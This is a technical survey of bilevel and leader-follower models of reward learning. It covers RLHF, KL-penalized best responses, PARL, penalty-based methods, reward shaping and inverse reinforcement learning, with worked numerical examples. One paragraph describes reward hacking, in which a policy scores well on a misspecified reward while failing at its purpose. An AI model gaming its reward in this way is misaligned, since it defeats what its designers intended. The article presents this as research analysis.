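# What bilevel and leader-follower models of reward learning assume about the learner

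## Reward learning as a problem with a leader and a follower

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour so that higher scores come more often. Reward learning is the part of the field concerned with where those scores come from. An engineer can write them by hand, work them out from recordings of an expert, or fit them to people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers of chat assistants use the last method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

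In reward learning, one party sets the reward, and a training procedure then produces behaviour in response. Researchers often write this as two optimization problems, one inside the other, or as a game between a leader who commits to a move and a follower who reacts to it. The mathematics is simple as long as the follower finds the best possible behaviour under the reward and pursues nothing else, as the inner problem requires. The usefulness of this framework depends on whether a large language model, trained for a limited number of steps, comes close to that, which is an empirical question.

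### The vocabulary, on one small example

As an example, suppose a language model receives one prompt and has three possible answers, A, B and C. Its policy π assigns a probability π(y) to each answer y. (In a task with many steps, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s.) Before any reward training, the model follows the reference policy, π₀, which gives A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01.

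A reward is a number r(y) that scores an answer, here 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A walking robot collects a reward at every step instead, and training then aims at the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1

Answering one prompt is a single step, so the return here equals the reward. Under the reference policy, the average reward is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11.

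A best response to this reward is a policy that exactly maximizes the training objective. If that objective is only the average reward, moving probability from A or B to C always raises it, so the best response is to always give C, for an average of 2. The reference policy has no effect on this result, even though C came up only once in a hundred times before training.

Developers of language models usually add a cost for moving away from the reference policy, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler). Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe its purpose as stabilizing training and limiting how far the model departs from the instruction-following behaviour it already has. In the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives, the policy has to maximize

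average reward − β × KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over the answers, the logarithm is natural, and the weight β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from π₀. KL is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π often gives answers that π₀ almost never gave.

For β = 0.5 the best response takes only a few lines to work out. At the optimum no small shift of probability from one answer to another can help, so r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must have the same value for all three answers. Solving for π(y) gives

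π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Product | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.426 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.598 | 0.546 | 0.259 |

The products sum to Z = 2.111, and dividing each by Z gives the last column, about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26 (rounded to sum to one). The model still gives A most often, although A has the lowest reward. This policy earns an average reward of 0.83 and has a KL of 0.92, so it scores 0.83 − 0.46 = 0.37 on the penalized objective. Always giving C would score 2 − 0.5 × log(100) = −0.30, which is lower than the 0.11 from leaving the model unchanged.

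Training a real language model does not go through this formula, since Z would then be a sum over every possible text. Policy gradient methods sample answers from the current policy instead, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely:

gradient of the average reward = average, over sampled answers, of r(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Suppose each answer has one adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The derivative for an answer's score is then π(y) × (r(y) − average reward). At the reference policy, this is −0.099 for A, +0.080 for B and +0.019 for C. The first step raises B's score about four times as much as C's because the model almost never produces C. The penalty has no effect yet, since its derivative is zero at the reference policy. In a case this small, enough steps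 would lead to the best response. A run that stops earlier returns an approximate response, which may be quite different.

One more formula covers rewards that come from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability of winning:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

With the rewards above, a judge would prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave these percentages and both best responses unchanged. A reward model is a network that developers train on such judgements to score answers no judge has seen.

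### From two firms to nested optimization

The leader-follower model comes from the economics of markets with two firms. In Augustin Cournot's model of 1838, two similar firms each decide how much to produce, and each reacts to the other. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 version, one firm, the leader, knows how the other will react and takes that into account, as Salas recounts in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025).

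Putting numbers into Salas's formulas shows how much a firm can gain by committing first. Suppose each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the total quantity on the market. When the firms move as equals, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm instead commits to a quantity q, the follower's best response is (12 − q) / 2. The leader's profit is then q × (6 − q/2), which is highest at q = 6. The follower responds with 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. If the follower's quantity were fixed at 3, the leader would earn more by making 4.5. The leader commits to 6 because the follower would respond to a smaller commitment by making more.

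Bilevel programming is the general form of the leader's calculation:

choose x to optimize f(x, y), where y must solve a second problem that depends on x

In the outer, or upper-level, problem, the leader chooses x to optimize an objective f. In the inner, or lower-level, problem, the follower responds with the y that optimizes its own objective. The problem is awkward because the follower's optimality is a constraint on the leader, who can influence y only by choosing an x whose best response gives a good value of f. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, counts the Bracken-McGill programs, which came from defence, production and marketing, among the early models of this kind. Salas dates the revival of the subject to the 1970s.

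Authors differ slightly on whether a Stackelberg game and a bilevel problem are the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that each is an instance of the other, and Salas uses the two names interchangeably. But *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) treats Stackelberg's game as the special case in which the lower level has a single solution.

The disagreement is about how to break ties between the follower's best responses. If the follower has exactly one best response y(x) to every x, the problem reduces to optimizing f(x, y(x)) over x alone, as Wang notes. If the follower has several, requiring y to solve a second problem no longer determines y, and the leader's objective has no definite value until someone adds a rule for choosing among them. In the optimistic or strong version, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, while in the pessimistic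 or weak version it breaks them against the leader.

The choice of rule for ties can matter a great deal. In an example from Salas, the leader picks x to minimize |x| + y, while the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy. The follower chooses 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and at x = 0 every y is equally good. An optimistic leader sets x = 0 and expects a total of 0. A pessimistic leader expects a total of 1 at x = 0, so a slightly negative x is better. But any negative x can be improved by moving it closer to zero, so the pessimistic leader has no best choice. The two concepts therefore coincide when the response is unique or when everyone has agreed on a rule for ties.

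### Three tasks in one template

In reward learning the leader's x is the reward, or the parameters of a network that computes it, and the follower's y is a policy. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, set up the general problem along these lines:

choose x to maximize f(x, πₓ), where πₓ maximizes Jₓ(π)

Jₓ(π) is the average return under the reward that x defines, minus any penalty. Reward design, inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning all fit this form and differ mainly in the choice of f.

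In reward design, the leader is an engineer who knows the goal but finds it hard to train on directly, perhaps because the environment gives a reward only at the very end. The follower is the agent in training, and the engineer wants the policy it learns. The upper objective is the leader's return, f = J(πₓ), where J uses the reward the engineer cares about. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) formulates a version in which the engineer adds a helpful term to the environment's reward. The follower maximizes the sum, while the leader's objective includes only the original reward. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the follower trains on one set of environments, while the leader wants good performance beyond them and measures this with a validation score.

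The score used in training is the proxy reward, and the quantity the designer cares about is the true reward. The leader, here the designer, can do better when the two differ, as the small example shows. Suppose the designer cares only about the average of the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty of weight 0.5 cannot be removed. If the designer passes those rewards on unchanged, their average is 0.83. If it passes on 0, 2 and 4 instead, the best response moves to 0.025, 0.138 and 0.837, and the average of the original rewards rises to 1.81.

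Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert. The leader is an analyst in search of a reward that would explain them, and f measures the fit, usually as a log-likelihood:

f(x, πₓ) = Σ log πₓ(a | s), summed over the recorded steps

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) uses this objective with a follower that maximizes return plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many actions. For a single choice, this bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that picks every action equally often. The paper describes the follower's policy as "a model of the expert's behavior". The lower level therefore represents both a learner that can be trained and might be deployed, and a hypothesis about how the demonstrator, often a person, made choices.

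A wrong hypothesis gives a wrong reward, however good the optimization. Suppose the recordings show A, B and C in the proportions 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259, and the analyst knows the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the formula for the penalized best response in reverse, with the reward as the unknown:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

An analyst who assumes β = 0.5 correctly infers a reward gap of 1 between A and B and between B and C. An analyst who assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 from the same recordings. If the expert had always chosen C, an analyst who modelled the expert without a penalty could not tell rewards of 0, 1, 2 for A, B and C from rewards of 0, 0, 100, since C is the best response to both.

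Preference learning replaces the recordings with comparisons. The leader is whoever fits the reward model, and f is the log-probability of the judges' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. The follower is the language model or robot in training. It too has a second role, because its policy produces the answers that the judges compare. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) built the formulation in *PARL* around this dependence, which they say the usual practice ignores.

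The dependence also makes the task a true bilevel problem. If the set of comparisons were fixed, f would not depend on the policy, and the problem would reduce to two separate steps, fitting the reward and then training on it. With on-policy data, meaning answers from the policy now in training, a change in the reward changes the policy, which changes the pairs that judges see and therefore the fit. In the small example, a pair of answers from the reference policy includes C about 2% of the time, while a pair from the penalized best response includes it 45% of the time. The best response without a penalty would produce only pairs of C with C, from which the leader could learn nothing about A or B.

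*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) applies the same set-up to the movement of a simulated walker and cheetah, with short stretches of motion in place of answers. The judges label the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differ most.

The formulations above treat the reward as the leader. Some papers, such as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), instead treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower.

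### What the template assumes about the learner

Salas offers three readings of a bilevel problem. It can describe a game in which the leader anticipates the follower, a sequence of moves, or the leader's problem alone, with the lower level as the leader's model of what the follower will do. The last reading seems to suit reward learning best, because a training run is not a player in any ordinary sense and the leader only needs πₓ to be a good prediction of the policy that training will produce. That prediction depends on four assumptions.

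The most obvious assumption is that the follower responds exactly, returning a policy that maximizes Jₓ rather than one that merely improves on the starting point. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) drops this assumption and evaluates the leader's choice by the policy that a finite run returns. A change of reward can then help the leader even if it leaves the optimum unchanged.

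The response must also be unique, or the leader needs a rule for ties. Chakraborty and colleagues consider only the case where it is unique. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues point out that reward design is well defined without a rule only if the optimal policy is unique or all optimal policies are worth the same to the leader. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a strongly convex penalty to a problem with finitely many situations and actions leaves a single optimal policy. The KL penalty has this effect in the small example. Without it, equal rewards for B and C would make every mixture of the two a best response.

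A leader who wants to improve the reward by small steps also needs the follower's response to change smoothly. These steps use the hypergradient, the derivative of the leader's objective that includes how the follower's response shifts, and it exists only if the response has a derivative. In the example without a penalty, raising C's reward from below B's has no effect on the policy until the two rewards are equal, and then the best response jumps from always B to always C.

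The template's remaining assumption is that the follower has a fixed objective, which is the reward it was given plus any penalty the designer wrote down. Garrido-Merchán's account of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward while failing at its purpose, depends on this assumption. On that account, the follower correctly optimizes the badly specified reward the leader committed to, much as a contractor might fulfill a badly written contract. The fault then lies with the leader's choice of reward, but only if the follower was in fact optimizing that reward.

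## The case for optimizing the reward through the fully trained policy

In preference learning, the reward shapes the policy whose behaviour the judges compare, and Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the usual training loop ignores this dependence when it refits the reward. The loop trains a policy on the current reward, collects judgements of its behaviour, and then refits the reward as if those judgements were a fixed dataset. It therefore picks the reward that best fits data from the previous policy, when it should fit data from the policy that the new reward will produce. They call the usual objective incorrect for this reason, and blame it for policies that drift away from what people want.

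Their alternative, PARL, scores a candidate reward by the policy that full training on it would give. Slightly simplified, the leader chooses reward parameters x to maximize

G(x) = average of Uₓ(τ), over trajectories τ from the best response to x

A trajectory records every situation and action in one run. For preference learning, τ is a pair of trajectories and Uₓ is the log-probability of the judge's choice, as before, but U can be any score the designer cares about. In one of the paper's examples, a designer chooses where to put a workbench to minimize the energy used by a robot arm, which learns to carry parts to wherever the bench is. In another, a government sets tax rates and households adjust how much they work and buy.

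### The hypergradient, step by step

To improve x by small steps, the leader needs the derivative of G. Write θ*(x) for the policy parameters of the best response, and P(τ; θ) for the probability of a trajectory under a policy with parameters θ. Then

G(x) = Σ P(τ; θ*(x)) × Uₓ(τ)

The reward parameters appear twice, once in the score and once in the probabilities, so the product rule gives two terms:

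dG/dx = average of ∇ₓUₓ(τ) + average of Uₓ(τ) × ∇ₓ log P(τ; θ*(x))

An ordinary reward-model update uses only the first term, which measures how the fit changes on the current trajectories. The second term, which Chakraborty and colleagues say earlier work left out, accounts for which trajectories become more or less common as the policy shifts.

The environment's own randomness does not depend on the reward, so log P changes only through the policy's choices:

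∇ₓ log P(τ; θ*(x)) = D × Σ ∇θ log π(a | s), where D = dθ*/dx

The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory, and D records how far each policy parameter at the optimum moves when a reward parameter moves. Usually nobody has a formula for θ*(x), but implicit differentiation gives D without one. At a best response, the gradient of the follower's objective J is zero. This stays true for every x, because θ* moves along with x:

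∇θ J(x, θ*(x)) = 0

Now differentiate both sides with respect to x, which enters directly through the reward and indirectly through θ*:

M + D × H = 0, and therefore D = −M H⁻¹

M is the mixed second derivative of J, taken once in x and once in θ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of J's second derivatives in θ. The derivation requires a unique best response and an invertible H, conditions that real training may not meet.

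A case with two answers shows the formula at work. Suppose the reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, the rewards are 0 for A and x for B, and the KL penalty has weight 0.5. Let p be the probability of B and let θ, the policy's only parameter, be the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). Then

∇θ J = p(1 − p) × (x − 0.5(θ − θ₀))

where θ₀ is the log-odds under the reference policy. At the optimum the last bracket is zero, which leaves M = p(1 − p) and H = −0.5 p(1 − p), so D = 2. For x = 1 the best response has p = 0.451, and p changes with x at a rate of 2 × 0.451 × 0.549 = 0.495. Raising B's reward from 1 to 1.1 should therefore raise its probability by about 0.05. It does, from 0.451 to 0.501.

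### The Hessian of the return

In the example H took one line, but for a policy that acts over many steps it has to come from samples. The formula that Chakraborty and colleagues print for it appears to be incomplete. To see why, start from the return without any penalty, with R(τ) for the total reward along a trajectory:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) × R(τ)

Since the derivative of P is P times the derivative of log P, the gradient has the same form as the policy gradient for single answers:

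∇J = Σ P(τ; θ) × R(τ) × ∇log P(τ; θ)

Both P and ∇log P depend on θ, and differentiating again produces a term for each:

H = average of R(τ) × [∇² log P(τ) + ∇log P(τ) ∇log P(τ)ᵀ]

The vector ∇log P is known as the score function, and the last item in the brackets is its outer product, the matrix of all products of its entries. The printed formula contains only the ∇² log terms. (It also groups the rewards by time step, which makes no difference here.)

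Omitting the outer product can change the sign of the second derivative. In the two-answer example with no penalty, x = 1 and p = 0.1, the average reward is p, and its second derivative in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0.072. The printed formula gives −0.009 because it leaves out the outer product, which contributes 0.081. Adding 10 to both rewards should not change how the policy moves, and the true second derivative stays at 0.072, but the printed formula then gives −0.909.

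The argument by implicit differentiation still holds with the correct H. But anyone who implemented the printed formula would follow the wrong direction. The paper's appendix also uses that formula to argue that H is invertible, so the invertibility argument would need to be redone.

### The algorithm and the robot tests

In PARL's algorithm, an inner loop holds the reward fixed and takes K policy-gradient steps. An outer loop then substitutes the resulting parameters for θ* in the formulas for M, H and the hypergradient, and takes one step on the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that over T such rounds the average squared hypergradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the averages in these formulas are known exactly, whereas a real run would estimate them from samples. It also requires the inner loop to converge to the optimum at a steady rate.

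The 2023 experiments with PARL used simulated robots, a two-legged walker and an arm that had to open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers stood in for people and compared pairs of clips using the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added. The baselines were PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from preferences, and PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds unlabelled clips and altered copies of labelled ones. Averaged over five random seeds, PARL performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines. After half a million steps, PARL's policy opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

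It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the hypergradient. PEBBLE also collects comparisons from its current policy, so measuring against it isolates the extra term in principle. But according to the appendix, the experiments used first-order approximations, which avoid second derivatives. (The error in the printed Hessian therefore probably did not harm the results.) SURF, also according to the appendix, had only limited augmented data and would improve significantly with more. Five seeds on a few robot tasks are also a small sample, and 63% is the best case among them.

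### Turning the constraint into a cost

Shen and colleagues want the same thing, a reward chosen by its effect on the trained policy, but they think implicit differentiation is a poor way to get it. The theory behind it usually assumes that the follower's problem has a single, well-curved optimum. The return of a reinforcement-learning policy does not have that shape in general, and its second derivatives are expensive to estimate. Their penalty method lets the leader propose a policy along with the reward, and charges the leader for any shortfall in that policy:

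minimize f(x, π) + λ × gap(x, π), over both x and π

Here f is the leader's loss, λ is a large number, and the gap is zero only when π is a best response. The simplest choice is the value penalty, the amount of return that π gives up:

gap(x, π) = (largest achievable Jₓ) − Jₓ(π)

In the three-answer example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the untrained model has a gap of 0.26, and a model that always gives C has a gap of 0.68.

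The method can go wrong if λ is small. Suppose the leader holds those rewards fixed and wants the highest average reward. With λ = 1, the minimum is at a policy that gives C 84% of the time and earns 1.81. Training on that reward would not produce this policy, because the best response earns only 0.83. With λ = 100, the proposed policy earns 0.85, close to the best response's 0.83. In general, Shen and colleagues prove that keeping the follower's gap within a tolerance δ requires a λ that grows like 1/δ.

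Their other choice, the Bellman penalty, looks at one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally ever after. A policy's score at s is its average Q*, minus a regularization cost such as the KL penalty. The gap is then

gap(x, π) = average over s of (best possible score at s − score of π at s)

The value penalty measures the full effect of a policy's mistakes, including later ones, while the Bellman penalty evaluates each decision as if all later decisions were optimal. The two agree when there is only one step, as with a single prompt. The Bellman penalty is better behaved as a function of the policy, and λ only has to grow like 1/√δ, but it requires some regularization in the follower's objective.

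The benefit of both penalties is that the gradient needs no second derivatives. For the value penalty, the derivative of the gap with respect to x is

(average total of ∇ₓr under the best response) − (average total of ∇ₓr under π)

Both averages come from ordinary samples. The two-answer case confirms that this recovers the hypergradient. If the leader wants B as often as possible, then f = −p. With λ = 10, the policy that minimizes the combined cost has p = 0.501, while the best response has p = 0.451. Multiplying the difference by λ gives 0.498, close to the 0.495 from implicit differentiation, and a larger λ brings it closer.

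The best response still appears in the formula, so the algorithm, PBRL, solves the follower's problem approximately in each round before moving x and π one step. For the convergence proof, Shen and colleagues assume that the "oracle" supplying this solution is accurate enough. The squared error in the penalty's gradient, multiplied by 20λ², must on average stay below a chosen tolerance plus an allowance for how far x and π are still moving. Errors can therefore be large early on, when x and π move a lot, but can't stay large later. Ruling out unrealistic policies requires a large λ, which makes the accuracy requirement stricter because of the factor λ². For regularized problems with finitely many situations and actions, they point to a known algorithm whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of λ² over the tolerance.

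Shen and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. The first used ten randomly generated leader-follower games with 100 situations and five actions for each player. Both penalties earned the leader more than a baseline in which each player improved only its own return, and the followers reached their best responses. The second used Atari games, with preferences generated from the game's score. On Seaquest, PBRL ended up level with the 2017 preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues but trained more stably. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, it scored higher than that method and comparably to an agent trained on the real score. In the third, a designer adjusted the payoffs of two competing players in five random environments, and PBRL gave the designer a higher reward than a method that differentiates through the players' learning steps.

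Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the penalty method needs and make it more general. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantees from finite tables to continuous situations and actions. They point out that practical algorithms often replace second derivatives with first-order approximations without knowing how much performance this loses. Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed the inner loop. Their algorithm updates the reward and two policies at the same time, with smaller steps for the reward so that the policies can adjust to its changes. It trains one policy on the reward alone and the other on both the reward and the leader's objective.

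Zeng and colleagues also gradually reduce the entropy bonus in the follower's objective, so that the method ends up solving the original problem without it. Their bound on the number of samples then grows like ε⁻¹⁰, where ε is the target for the squared hypergradient. With a fixed bonus it grows like ε⁻³, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 8 rather than by about 1,000. These are worst-case bounds, but they suggest that following an exact best response is much harder than following a smoothed one. However, smoothing can hurt the leader. On a 10 × 10 grid where the leader placed the goal, both fixed bonuses they tried gave the leader a worse result.

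### Reward shaping as a two-level problem

Reward shaping adds extra rewards for intermediate progress to a task whose own reward is rare. Three years before PARL, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, had already put it in two-level form. They start from a shaping reward F that somebody has written, perhaps badly, and learn how much weight z to give it in each situation:

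training reward = r(s, a) + z(s, a) × F(s, a)

As in reward design generally, the leader chooses z to maximize the return on r alone. The leader's gradient again depends on how the policy changes with the weights, and Hu and colleagues try three approximations, none of which differentiates an exact best response. The first feeds the weights to the policy as an extra input, which makes the dependence explicit. The second differentiates through only the latest policy update, and the third carries the derivative forward from one update to the next.

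The tests used a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, with results averaged over 20 runs. In the version with discrete actions, a standard learner lasted 170 steps. With a helpful shaping reward, every method came close to 200. The shaping reward was then reversed, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it pushed the pole back towards upright. Adding this reward at full weight kept performance low throughout. In the version with continuous actions, the two methods that differentiate through updates still reached about 180 steps, and the extra-input method reached 130. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

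A much simpler baseline, with a single learned weight for all situations, did better and learned faster than any of the three, with both the helpful reward and the reversed one. The more flexible weights did better when Hu and colleagues made the shaping reward helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) criticizes the method for needing a useful shaping reward to begin with, and builds one from scratch. The reversed test suggests that the method needs only a shaping reward that contains some information about the task, even if it rewards the wrong behavior.

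In the problem as Hu and colleagues write it, the leader would gain nothing from shaping if the follower really returned the best policy for its training reward. The leader could set z to zero, the follower would then maximize r, and no other reward could lead to a higher return on r. (This changes if the follower has a cost that the leader does not share, such as a KL penalty.) Shaping helps because actual learners stop short of the optimum, and a better reward gets them closer to it in the same amount of training.

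*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier line of work as choosing the reward to improve a bounded agent. It also reports settings in which potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, substantially harms performance. The shaping results therefore support choosing a reward by its effect on the learner, but they give much less support to the stronger claim that the exact best response is the right way to measure that effect.

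### What the hypergradient adds to fresh data

The case against fitting a reward once, on fixed comparisons, is strong. In the three-answer example, comparisons from the reference policy rarely include C, the answer that training will make much more common. This hardly matters if the reward model can represent the true reward and has plenty of data on every pair. But if data is limited, or the reward model cannot fit the true reward everywhere, the source of the comparisons determines where the reward model makes errors.

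But collecting fresh comparisons fixes this without a hypergradient, as PEBBLE already did. PARL adds the second term in the derivative, which accounts for how the data will shift. Judging that term requires an experiment that separates its effect from that of the fresh data.

Zeng and colleagues ran an experiment on language models. They trained a small four-layer transformer to write tweets with positive sentiment, using another as the reward model. A rule-based sentiment scorer replaced the human judge. One baseline was standard RLHF, which fits the reward model on samples from the starting model and then freezes it. The other alternated between reward and policy updates on fresh pairs but left out the hypergradient's second term. The full method produced clearly more positive tweets than either baseline, which they attribute to the coupling between reward and policy that the baselines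 neglect. The result favours PARL's argument, but the models were tiny, the judge was a fixed formula, and there was no KL penalty.

It is also unclear whether the second term made the reward model more accurate, and the three-answer example gives a reason for doubt. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the KL penalty has weight 0.5, and the judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, choosing at random between identical answers. On comparisons from the policy trained on the true reward, the true reward has an average log-probability of −0.573, slightly higher than the −0.574 for a wrong reward of 0, 0.9 and 2.1. But PARL's objective evaluates each reward on comparisons from the policy trained on that reward. The wrong reward then gets −0.563, which is higher than the true reward's −0.573.

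This happens because the wrong reward shifts the policy from B to C, so more pairs compare A with C, the easiest choice to predict. The objective that Chakraborty and colleagues present as corrected can therefore score a reward that makes the judges' choices easier to guess higher than one that describes their preferences correctly. Refitting on fresh comparisons without the second term would leave a correct reward estimate unchanged. The problem comes from using predictive fit as the leader's goal, and it does not arise when the leader can measure the true return directly, as in reward shaping.

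The wrong reward also produces the better policy in this example. It raises the average true reward from 0.83 to 0.89 because it exaggerates C's lead, which offsets some of the KL penalty. The tweet experiment measured only the sentiment of the output, so its result could come from a more accurate reward model or from one whose exaggeration offsets the KL penalty.

For large language models, the more immediate obstacle is computation. The Hessian of a policy with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. Even methods that avoid storing the full matrix need a nearly optimal policy, or one that is updated as the reward changes, and each new policy requires new comparisons. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the computational burden of the two-level formulation as substantial. It builds on SAIL, a 2024 method that reduces the two levels to one. *Oracle-Robust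 Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same reduction, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it from pairs to ranked lists. In this extension, the gradient still has a term for how the policy's own data shift, but computing it no longer requires a Hessian or an inner training loop.

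## The case for replacing the trained policy with a formula

Training the follower again for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, and computing the hypergradient adds more. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus avoids much of this work by giving the follower's problem an exact solution. That solution can be substituted into the leader's objective, which leaves one problem to solve instead of two. This suits large language models because it removes the need to compute the Hessian and sometimes the need for reinforcement learning.

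### Deriving the formula

The three-answer example used the best response π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. To prove that no other policy does as well, solve this for the reward, which gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Putting this in place of r(y) in the KL-penalized objective J(π) cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

KL is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximizer. The best value is β log Z, which in the example is 0.5 × log 2.111 = 0.37, as before. Any other policy's value is lower by β × KL(π, π\*). π\* also changes smoothly with the reward, unlike the best response without a penalty.

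Tasks with many steps need more work, because an action also affects later rewards. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the solution is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average V of the next situation, and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q and V are "soft" values: they include the entropy bonus as well as the reward. Each depends on the other, so a program has to find them by repeated substitution, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Treating a language model's whole answer as one action avoids the repeated substitution, but then Z is a sum over every possible answer.

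### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

In their 2022 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues use the formula to simplify the leader's gradient. The leader wants reward parameters x that make the expert's recorded actions likely:

L(x) = average over expert trajectories of Σ γᵗ log πₓ(aₜ | sₜ)

By the formula, log πₓ is Q − V, and Q is the reward plus the discounted V of the next situation. Each step therefore contributes a reward, plus the next V, minus the current V. When the steps are added up, every V cancels except the first:

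L(x) = (expert's average return under x) − (average V at the start)

The V at the start is the highest return, bonus included, that any policy can reach. Since πₓ already achieves this maximum, a small shift in the policy has no first-order effect on it. A change in the reward then matters only through the rewards that πₓ collects, which gives

∇L = (average total of ∇ₓr under the expert) − (average total of ∇ₓr under πₓ)

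Both totals are discounted, and both averages come from ordinary samples. The matrices M and H have disappeared.

For a single choice with a separate reward for each answer, the derivative for an answer is its frequency in the recordings minus its probability under the policy. Suppose an expert picks A, B and C in the proportions 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which is the soft-optimal response to rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If an analyst starts with equal rewards, the policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so the derivatives are −0.24, −0.09 and +0.33. Adjusting the rewards along these derivatives raises C's reward and lowers A's until the policy matches the recordings. B's reward falls at first but returns to its starting value, which is then halfway between the other two.

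Sampling from πₓ would still require solving the follower's problem for every reward, so the algorithm approximates πₓ instead. In each round it computes Q for the current reward and policy, then makes the new policy's action probabilities proportional to exp(Q). It then samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy, and moves the reward along the difference between their totals. The reward steps have to be small enough for the policy to stay close to πₓ as the reward changes.

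Zeng and colleagues prove that with K rounds and steps proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient and the average error in the policy's log-probabilities both shrink like 1/√K. The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and does not change abruptly, and that every policy settles quickly into a stable long-run pattern of situations. It also assumes exact values of Q, so it does not cover the practical version, which uses a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For a neural-network reward, the theorem shows only that the gradient becomes small. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, L is concave, so any point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

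With one expert trajectory per task, the better of the method's two versions scored highest among the learning methods on all five simulated robots. Its margin over f-IRL, an earlier method, was often small compared with the variation between the six random seeds, and f-IRL led on two tasks when there were ten trajectories.

A transfer test measures the quality of the learned reward more directly. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot and used it to train a robot with two legs disabled. The second robot scored 188 with this reward, 156 with f-IRL's reward and 320 with the true reward. IQ-Learn, which removes the nesting by learning only Q, scored about −1. Zeng and colleagues attribute this low score to Q's dependence on how the original robot moved.

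### When the demonstrator does not follow the formula

The derivation treats the expert as soft-optimal, which is a strong assumption about people. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the expert picks C 90% of the time and otherwise picks A or B at random. The three answers then appear in the recordings in the proportions 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. An analyst using the formula would conclude that C is better than the others by log 18 = 2.9, and that A and B are equally good. This does little harm while C is available, but if C is removed, the inferred reward gives no reason to prefer B to A. Zeng and colleagues want accurate rewards so that they can predict behaviour in changed conditions like this.

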